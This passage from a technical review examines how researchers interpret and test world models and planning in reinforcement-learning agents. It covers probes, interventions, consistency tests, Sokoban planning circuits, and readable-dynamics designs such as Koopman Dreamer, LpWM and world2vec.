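3. A dynamics predictor produces its own version, ẑ, from the memory alone.
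4. Other networks use h and z to predict the reward, predict whether the episode continues, and reconstruct the image.

Training balances two goals, as *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes. Reconstruction keeps information about the image in the latent vector, while a penalty favours latent vectors that are easy to predict. The policy then trains on imagined rollouts, in which the model repeats steps 1 and 3 without images, the policy chooses actions, and the reward network supplies rewards. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) points out that the policy therefore learns from latent states, not pixels.

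If the vehicle's agent had only a camera, a single image could show the vehicle's position but not its speed. The agent would have to get the speed from its memory, so an engineer might look for it there.

### What a probe shows and what an intervention adds

A probe is a simple regression or classifier trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. To look for speed, for example, an engineer records the activations and the true speed at many moments, fits a linear regression, and tests it on new data. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

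A good probe score shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Suppose the world model's latent vector has two entries that both equal the speed, and the dynamics network uses only one of them. A probe could read the speed perfectly from the unused entry. An intervention, which changes an activation and then runs the rest of the network, can show which entry the network uses. Adding 0.2 to the used entry should raise the predicted speed after 0.1 seconds by 0.19, since the vehicle keeps 95% of its speed over that time, while adding 0.2 to the unused entry leaves the prediction unchanged.

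### Ball and paddle positions

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, a workshop paper at the ICLR machine learning conference, probed two world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next image by removing noise from a random one. These are the R² scores of linear probes on Breakout, using each model's best layer:

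| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The results for the paddle and the game score show little about what the models learned, because a probe can read both from the raw image. The results for the ball are more informative because a linear regression couldn't extract its position from the pixels, even though the image contains it. Small neural probes raised the score for the ball's horizontal position to 0.91 for both models, and the linear probes scored at least 0.95 on Pong. Zhang concludes that the models represent the state of the game approximately linearly.

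In IRIS, however, the part that turns images into tokens already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer, which predicts what happens next, added only 0.02. The probes covered positions but not velocities, so they don't show whether either model represents the ball's motion.

Zhang then shifted IRIS's activations along the directions the probes had found and measured how much the predicted tokens changed, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The size of the shift correlated with the size of the change at 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations.

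The correlation is weak evidence for that. For small shifts in almost any direction that affects the output, the KL divergence grows with the square of the shift. Evenly spaced numbers starting at zero have a correlation of about 0.97 with their own squares, so a random direction might have given just as high a correlation. Zhang doesn't report testing random directions as a control. A more convincing test would be to shift the activations towards "paddle further left" and check whether the paddle moves left in the predicted image.

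### Following a changed velocity

*Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tests whether an intervention has the intended effect on a model's later predictions. The main model is a recurrent network that predicts the motion of two discs bouncing around a square arena. Its internal state has 192 numbers, although eight numbers, giving the discs' positions and velocities, describe the discs completely. The experiment has no policy, and all actions are zero.

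In earlier work, they changed a disc's velocity inside the model by adding a combination of four fixed directions to the 192 numbers. A fitted linear rule computes the four coefficients from the requested change and the discs' current state. After this single addition, the model predicts the next 12 steps without further observations, and in these predictions the discs roughly follow the path that the new velocity implies.

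The new paper tracks the correction, the difference between the changed and unchanged internal states. After one step, only 0.8–13.7% of its squared length still lay along the original four directions, compared with an average of 2% for a random direction. Physics explains some of this movement, since a changed velocity soon changes the position as well. But one step lasts only 0.25 time units, so physics alone seems unlikely to explain why the correction left those directions so quickly.

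Chen and Liu also calculated how the four directions should change from step to step. They multiplied the directions by the network's Jacobian at each step, which gives the effect of a small change on the next state. The resulting directions contained 87–97% of the correction after one step and 88–98% after 12. For a very small correction the figure would be 100% by construction, so these values mainly show that a linear approximation still gives the right directions for changes of this size.

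As a functional test, they restarted the model from the correction that the Jacobians predicted. Across nine trained models, this kept 74–103% of the original correction's benefit. A different type of recurrent network gave similar results with six directions. But when they used one linear map to predict the correction's effect on the next eight steps, the typical error ranged from 19% to 116% of the effect.

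Chen and Liu conclude that the correction continues to lie along only a few directions, but that these directions change over time. The right directions for changing a velocity at one moment therefore may not be right a step later. Chen and Liu also caution that being able to change the model along four directions doesn't imply that four numbers could replace its internal state.

### High reward with poor predictions

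A probe can also give a perfect score for a world model that predicts badly. Suppose the latent state contains the vehicle's exact speed, but the dynamics network has the sign of drag wrong. The probe examines only the latent state, so it misses the fault. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) demonstrates this on cart-pole with a planner that uses the true simulator. When noise was added to the simulator's predictions, the probe scores stayed perfect while the reward fell.

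They therefore test the dynamics separately. In a faithful model, encoding a state and then predicting the next latent state should give the same result as letting the real system move and then encoding the outcome:

$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s,a))$$

Here f is the real system, f̂ is the learned dynamics and r is the map from real states to latent states. A faithful model must also give different states different latent vectors. Latent rollout consistency measures agreement over several steps as the R² between the predicted latent states and those encoded from what really happened.

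They tested three world models on a pendulum, cart-pole swing-up and a two-link arm. DreamerV3 needed 1,536 numbers for its latent state, even for the cart-pole's five state variables. TD-MPC2 learns to predict rewards and values but doesn't reconstruct images. LeWM learns only to predict its own latent states from recorded data, and a planner uses it afterwards. The table shows some of the cart-pole results:

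| Model | Input | Consistency, 10 steps | Consistency, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image and true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | One image and true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

With images, TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward as with the true state, although its predictions were nearly useless after 30 steps. LeWM predicted far better but earned much less reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that TD-MPC2's policy and value networks compensate for errors in its dynamics model. LeWM has no such networks, and swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps.

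According to the abstract, none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. This seems too strong, since LeWM with the true state had nearly perfect consistency and a high reward. The comparison may also favour LeWM, because all the consistency tests used motion from a random policy, which also supplied half of LeWM's training data. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 trained on their own experience, so their predictions may be better in the states they normally visit.

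Probes helped locate one cause of the poor predictions, as they recovered velocities less accurately than positions. Their errors were mostly 0–7% of those from a control probe trained on shuffled data for positions, but 3–22% for velocities, and were larger for models that used images. Supplying the true velocities improved the predictions of TD-MPC2 and LeWM but not those of DreamerV3, perhaps because DreamerV3's encoder received the velocities but its dynamics predictor did not.

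Missing velocities were only part of the problem. In another experiment, LeWM received the cart-pole's true state scrambled by a reversible nonlinear function, which loses no information. It still solved the task after one layer of scrambling but failed after two.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Some model-free agents also represent the future. Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a grid puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

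In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network with three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid. They trained a linear probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. A similar probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square. Both did far better than probes trained on the raw board.

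Together, the probes' predictions for all the squares form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow from both ends, and the agent sometimes abandons one that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the probes predicted its later behaviour better, as expected if the agent kept refining a plan.

To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short and a long solution. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a direction vector to the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long way in 90–99% of cases, compared with 28–34% for random vectors of similar size. For routes along which it pushed a box, the probe's vectors succeeded in 56–81% of cases and random vectors in 4–32%. The random vectors' success rates varied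 widely, so disrupting the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent take the long one.

### From probes to the network's weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain how a similar network builds its plan. They inspected all 96 of its channels, each a map with one number per square. Many of these channels can be read without a probe, because a high value means that the agent will push a box off that square in one particular direction. They counted 59 path channels, including those for the agent's own movements and for mixed directions.

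The connections between the channels carry out a search:

1. The network activates path channels near the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Other weights copy each activation to the next square in its direction, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker connections allow turns.
3. Walls produce negative values, which stop a path and spread back along it, so the dead end disappears.
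4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.
5. A separate group of channels picks out the next move at the agent's position.

When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Editing the channels that represent box movements forced a different move 86% of the time, and editing those that represent agent movements did so 53% of the time. Interventions with probes had succeeded 83% of the time for box movements and 21% for agent movements. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan.

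The account also predicts behaviour that would be hard to guess from watching the agent. The agent usually takes short routes because their two ends meet sooner, but the mechanism never compares lengths. To test this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes, each two squares from the target, and it chose the one with 13 squares over the one with seven. Training had penalised every extra step, so the agent's learned preference differs slightly from its reward.

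The researchers also used this account of the agent's planning to fix a failure. The agent had trained on boards of 10 × 10 squares, and on much larger ones its plans faded before they reached the target. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let the agent solve one type of maze at sizes up to 25 × 25, rather than 15 × 15. Larger factors could make the activations chaotic.

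### Compared with an equation

The Sokoban account is unusually detailed, but 21 channels still have no clear meaning. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan. They found the same main mechanisms in four more training runs, but only for this architecture and this game. The network's layout also made the analysis easier because its channels match the squares of the board, a correspondence that a robot's controller may lack.

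A policy written as a short formula has no unexplained parts. Anyone can calculate its action in a new state by hand, whereas reliably predicting the Sokoban agent's next move still requires running the network. An engineer can also use a formula in a proof, as with the vehicle's top speed. A partial explanation of a network isn't enough for a proof, because the unexplained parts might matter in a case the proof has to cover.

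A probe provides even less than the Sokoban account. It shows the engineer where the model encodes speed, but not how the model predicts speed will change. To learn that, the engineer could decode the speed before and after many predicted steps and fit a sparse equation to the decoded values. If this gave v′ = 1.05v + 0.2u for steps of 0.1 seconds, the model would have the sign of drag wrong, because speed would grow when u = 0.

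This equation would explain the world model post hoc, and it could be accurate only if the decoded quantities determined their own next values. Chen and Liu call this property closure, and their experiments don't show whether it holds. An engineer who needs closure may do better to build it into the world model from the start.

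## Can a neural world model be built so that its dynamics are readable?

A world model can earn high reward with the wrong dynamics, so training for reward alone doesn't ensure that the dynamics we read from it are correct. Suppose the vehicle's one-step planner, which can only coast or open the throttle fully, uses a model with the sign of drag wrong, v′ = 1.05v + 0.2u. The planner would start coasting at a speed of 0.857 instead of 0.947. Once up to speed, the real vehicle would stay between 0.81 and 1.01, close enough to its target of 1 that its reward would barely reveal the error.

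A world model can also predict well but be of little use for control. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) retrained the world model LeWM on their own recordings of a simulated reaching arm. One second ahead, it predicted its own latent states with a consistency of 95%, yet the planner that used it earned a reward of only 21 out of 1,000. They suggest that the planner tries action sequences leading to states that are rare in the recordings, where the predictions fail. Engineers therefore have to test a world model's predictions and its usefulness for control separately.

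### Readable state and readable dynamics

*Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao et al., 2025) distinguishes a readable state from readable dynamics. The state is readable if the latent vector corresponds to physical variables such as position and speed, and the dynamics are readable if the latent vector also changes the way those variables do. The paper's definition of a model with both properties resembles the consistency condition in the previous section. Predicting the next latent vector and then decoding it into physical variables must give the same result as decoding the current vector and then applying the physics. A model that meets this condition is faithful but not necessarily readable, because a network with a million weights could meet it without anyone being able to follow its calculation.

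They propose four principles for building such models:

1. Divide the latent vector into parts with separate jobs. A driving model might have one part for the car's own motion, one for other road users and one for the rest of the scene.
2. Make the latent vector respond to changes in the image as a person would expect. Moving the lander sideways in the picture should change its latent position by a matching amount, and a brighter picture should leave the physical variables alone.
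3. Use every available kind of supervision, from exact measurements to rough ranges or the knowledge that motion is smooth.
4. Generate each object in the predicted image with its own small decoder, so that a program can verify the decoders one at a time.

Peper and colleagues rated 48 world models on how readable their state and dynamics are. None was strong on both, and DreamerV3 was weak on both. WorldCloner, which learns symbolic rules, and an earlier model by two of the same researchers were strong on dynamics but only moderate on state. Several driving models were stronger on state than on dynamics, because they use a readable map of occupied space but predict how it changes with a black box. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements.

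Their experiments on images of Cart Pole and Lunar Lander were small. The first three principles generally reduced errors in predicting the physical state, although the second helped less on Cart Pole. For the fourth, they replaced one image decoder with three smaller ones. This cut parameters by 28% on Cart Pole and 78% on Lunar Lander, but raised the image error by 81% and 63%. They call the image quality comparable, but that is hard to accept for Lunar Lander, where a standard measure of image similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.63.

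### Dynamics with readable eigenvalues

One way to make latent dynamics easier to read is to make them linear. This relies on an idea that B. O. Koopman published in 1931: a nonlinear system can become linear if one tracks suitable functions of its state. The equation dv/dt = −v², which has no exact polynomial version in discrete time, is an example. Over a step Δt, the reciprocal of the speed follows a simple rule:

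$$\frac{1}{v_{k+1}} = \frac{1}{v_k} + \Delta t$$

A model that tracks 1/v only has to add a constant at each step. For most systems, no short list of functions makes the motion exactly linear, so a neural network has to learn functions that make it approximately linear. Actions complicate this further. If a throttle adds u to dv/dt, then w = 1/v changes at a rate of 1 − w²u, so the throttle's effect depends on the state.

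Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Dreamer*, build this idea into DreamerV3. They replace the network that updates the model's memory, here written φ, with

$$\phi_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left(A\phi_t + Ba_t + H(\phi_t,a_t) + Cz_t\right)$$

The matrix A describes what happens without actions. B gives each action a fixed effect, and H adds an effect that depends on the state. The vector z contains corrections from the random part of DreamerV3's latent state, and the clipping function keeps the numbers from growing too large.

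The matrix A divides the memory into pairs of numbers. At each step, it rotates pair i by an angle θᵢ and multiplies its length by a radius ρᵢ, which training can adjust only within set limits. The radius and angle give the pair's eigenvalues, and from them a reader can work out how quickly a pattern fades and oscillates. A pattern halves in about 14 steps if the radius is 0.95, and in about four if it is 0.85. A pair that turns by 0.1 radians per step returns to its starting direction after about 63 steps.

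The vehicle's dynamics have a single eigenvalue, 0.951, which is the coefficient of speed in the exact equation for steps of 0.1 seconds. It corresponds to the drag rate of 0.5 and stays the same whatever scale or sign an encoder gives the speed.

But the eigenvalues of A describe only part of Koopman Dreamer. When the model predicts without new observations, a neural network computes z from φ, so the complete step isn't linear even when the action is zero. In a drone task, the largest learned radius was 0.881. With A alone, at most 0.03% of any pattern would remain after 64 steps, the length of the prediction tests. Anything the model retains for that long must pass through the other terms, so a reader who relied on the eigenvalues would underestimate its memory. The reader would also have at least 1,024 pairs to interpret, and Li and colleagues don't match any of them to a physical motion.

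The model did well as a controller in their tests. With sensor readings as input, it scored higher than DreamerV3 on eight of nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The DreamerV3 scores came from a published benchmark. Over 64-step predictions, the model's average error on those readings was 23% lower than DreamerV3's. In the drone task, a simulated flight through a forest using laser range readings, it reached the target in 74% of 240 flights, compared with 54% for DreamerV3. Each figure comes from a single trained agent.

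The limits on the radii had little effect on that success rate. The drone reached its target in 57 of 80 flights with them and 58 without them. They reduced prediction errors, though, and made the controls much smoother. By contrast, removing H, the state-dependent effect of the actions, cut the number of successful flights to seven.

Tighter limits weren't always better. When Li and colleagues varied the upper limit on the radius, the smallest limit gave the lowest error in the latent state but not in the predicted sensor readings. A model that shrinks everything towards zero can predict its own latent state easily while losing information that a controller needs.

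### Active units that mark the regime

A linear step suits smooth motion, but contact changes the dynamics abruptly. Suppose the vehicle drives on both asphalt and sand. A latent vector would be easier to read if one set of units were active on asphalt and another on sand, and the magnitudes of their activations gave the speed. *LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model to have this kind of structure.

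LpWM is a variant of LeWM. Because both learn only to predict their own latent states, they need a penalty to stop the encoder from giving every image the same vector, which would be trivial to predict. LeWM's penalty pushes the latent vectors towards a normal distribution, in which practically no entry is exactly zero. LpWM sets negative entries to zero and pushes the rest towards a distribution that has many zeros. LpWM is still less sparse than SINDy, with 28–63% of its units active on average.

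The theoretical motivation comes from an extreme case in which the state space is divided into N small cells, each with its own latent unit that is 1 when the system is in that cell and 0 otherwise. For any given action, a matrix of zeros and ones can move the 1 from each cell to the cell the system enters next, so the dynamics are exactly linear in the latent vector. With d state variables, the discretization error shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d). Cart Pole has four variables, so 100 intervals for each would require 100 million units. The matrix would also be a lookup table, and it would be hard to read a law such as drag from it.

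Kuang and colleagues tested whether a milder form of sparsity makes the dynamics easier to learn. In PushT, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, working from images. They combined sparse and dense latent vectors with predictors of different complexity:

| Predictor | Advantage of LpWM over LeWM in success rate |
|---|---|
| Transformer, one or six layers | No clear difference |
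| State-dependent linear map plus a nonlinear layer | 36–45 points |
| Fixed linear map plus a nonlinear layer | 24–57 points |
| Linear map of the last three latent states | 11–23 points |
| Linear map of the last latent state only | Both fail |

The ranges cover latent vectors with 384 to 4,096 entries. Sparsity therefore helped only when the predictor was neither too simple for the task nor powerful enough to succeed without it. On an easier navigation task, even the simplest predictor succeeded nearly every time with either sparse or dense vectors. LpWM beat a dense version that used a different penalty, VICReg, even when both used the six-layer transformer, so the choice of dense model also matters. For each combination, Kuang and colleagues report the best result from a search over training settings, based on 50 test runs, so small differences mean little.

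To see what the active units represent, they built a room with zones that each push the agent in a different direction. The set of active units identified the zone with 94–99% accuracy, while the sizes of the activations gave a better estimate of the agent's position than the set did. The accuracy alone is weak evidence that the set represents the zone, since anything that encodes position also determines the zone. Stronger evidence is that the set changed sharply at the zone boundaries, even when the images didn't show them.

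In a task with a robot arm and a cube, sparsity alone didn't reveal the important change, which was the gripper touching the cube. Changes in the active set correlated strongly with the arm's motion (0.87) but hardly at all with contact (0.05). Kuang and colleagues then penalized changes in the active set between consecutive images. The strongest penalty raised the correlation with contact to 0.61 and lowered the one with the arm's motion to 0.40, while planning success stayed the same. An engineer who didn't already know when contact occurred would have trouble choosing the penalty's strength.

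The experiments on zones and contact all used the six-layer transformer as the predictor. A reader could tell from the active units which regime the model was in, but not how it predicted the next state. Only the other experiments used the simpler predictors, and they didn't examine what the active units meant.

### Learning rates of change without reward

World2vec aims for faithful dynamics first. It learns from recorded observations and actions, without rewards, as follows:

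1. An encoder turns three consecutive images into a latent vector, which can therefore include velocities.
2. A dynamics model computes the vector's rate of change from the vector and the action.
3. The method adds this change over a short time step and repeats the process for up to 40 steps.
4. Training reduces the difference between each predicted vector and the one the encoder produces from the images that really followed. A penalty again keeps the encoder from giving every image the same vector.

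Predicting many steps exposes errors that are hard to see in one. Suppose the vehicle coasts from a speed of 1 and the model has the sign of drag wrong. After 0.02 seconds, the true speed is 0.99 and the predicted speed is 1.01. After 40 such steps, the true speed is 0.67 and the predicted speed is 1.49. On images of cart-pole, one version of world2vec had a one-second consistency of 0% when trained on single steps and 95% when trained on 40.

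Schmidt and colleagues compared the models on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using images. World2vec's scores here are for the version with the better rewards, and the consistency column gives the average over the three tasks:

| Model | Parameters | Consistency, 1 second | Pendulum reward | Reaching reward | Cart-pole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 17 million | 52% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
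| TD-MPC2 | 5 million | 16% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 18 million | 0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| World2vec | 0.3 million | 98% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

World2vec is 17 times smaller than TD-MPC2 and 57 times smaller than DreamerV3. It trained on 200,000 recorded images per task, while those two used up to a million steps they collected by interacting with the environment. But the pendulum and cart-pole recordings started from random angles and speeds, which are far easier to set up in a simulator than on a physical machine. The planner also received images of the goal. The consistency test used motion from random actions, the same kind of data world2vec had trained on.

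The reaching result depends on the control rate. World2vec earned 895 when it chose 8.3 actions per second, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 chose 25. At 25 actions per second, the same version earned 618, less than either of them, and another version earned 759. The abstract's claim of state-of-the-art control from pixels therefore seems too strong, especially as world2vec failed on cart-pole. Its consistency on that task was 98%, but it picked out the correct future image from about 500 alternatives only 39% of the time. When the encoder received scrambled positions and angles instead of images, world2vec solved the task.

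In all these control tests, a neural network computed the rate of change, so a person couldn't read the dynamics. Schmidt and colleagues tested a readable version on 71 chaotic systems without actions or images. They passed each system's state through a random network to produce 50 numbers, then trained the encoder together with a SINDy model. Overall, SINDy's sparse polynomials predicted about as well as a neural network.

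With enough random disturbance in the motion, the latent vector was usually close to a linear mixture of the true variables, with a median R² of 0.97. Without disturbance, the median was about 0.7. Such a mixture can still hide a simple law. If an encoder represented the speed in dv/dt = −v² as s = 2v + 1, the equation would become

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -0.5\,s^2 + s - 0.5$$

and one term would turn into three. To print a recognisable equation, Schmidt and colleagues used the true states to convert the latent variables back. They show the result for one system, which they chose from the ten with the best predictions because its equations agreed best across three training runs. They also told the method the highest power in each system's equations. So the results across all 71 systems support its predictions better than its ability to recover equations.

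### What could a person check?

The reversed sign of drag makes a useful test of readability:

| Model | How a reader could find the error | Input in the control tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse equation | Read the sign of the drag term | Sensor readings |
| Koopman Dreamer | Look for a radius above 1, although the fault could be in the other terms | Sensor and laser readings |
| LpWM | Simulate a coasting vehicle, since the active units don't show the sign | Images |
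| World2vec with a neural network | Simulate a coasting vehicle and decode its speed | Images |
| World2vec with SINDy | Convert the equation to speed, then read the sign | No control tests |

None of the three new designs combines control from images with dynamics readable as an equation. The SINDy autoencoder that Wolf and colleagues used for flow control comes closest, but its inputs were velocities rather than images, and its latent variables had no fixed meaning. If an engineer can measure the relevant quantities, an explicit equation is still much easier to check.

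The results for all three designs come from the teams that built them, and outside tests can give very different results. When Schmidt and colleagues tested LeWM, it reached 82% of nearby goals after training on its developers' published recordings, but 15% after retraining on recordings that Schmidt's team made of the same arm. LpWM shares most of LeWM's design, so it needs the same kind of test.

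None of the three papers reports a study with people. The studies in earlier sections tested explanations of an agent's actions, so they don't show whether an engineer would understand a list of eigenvalues or a set of active units. A direct test would give engineers several versions of a world model, one with its drag reversed, and measure how often they find the altered version and how long they take.
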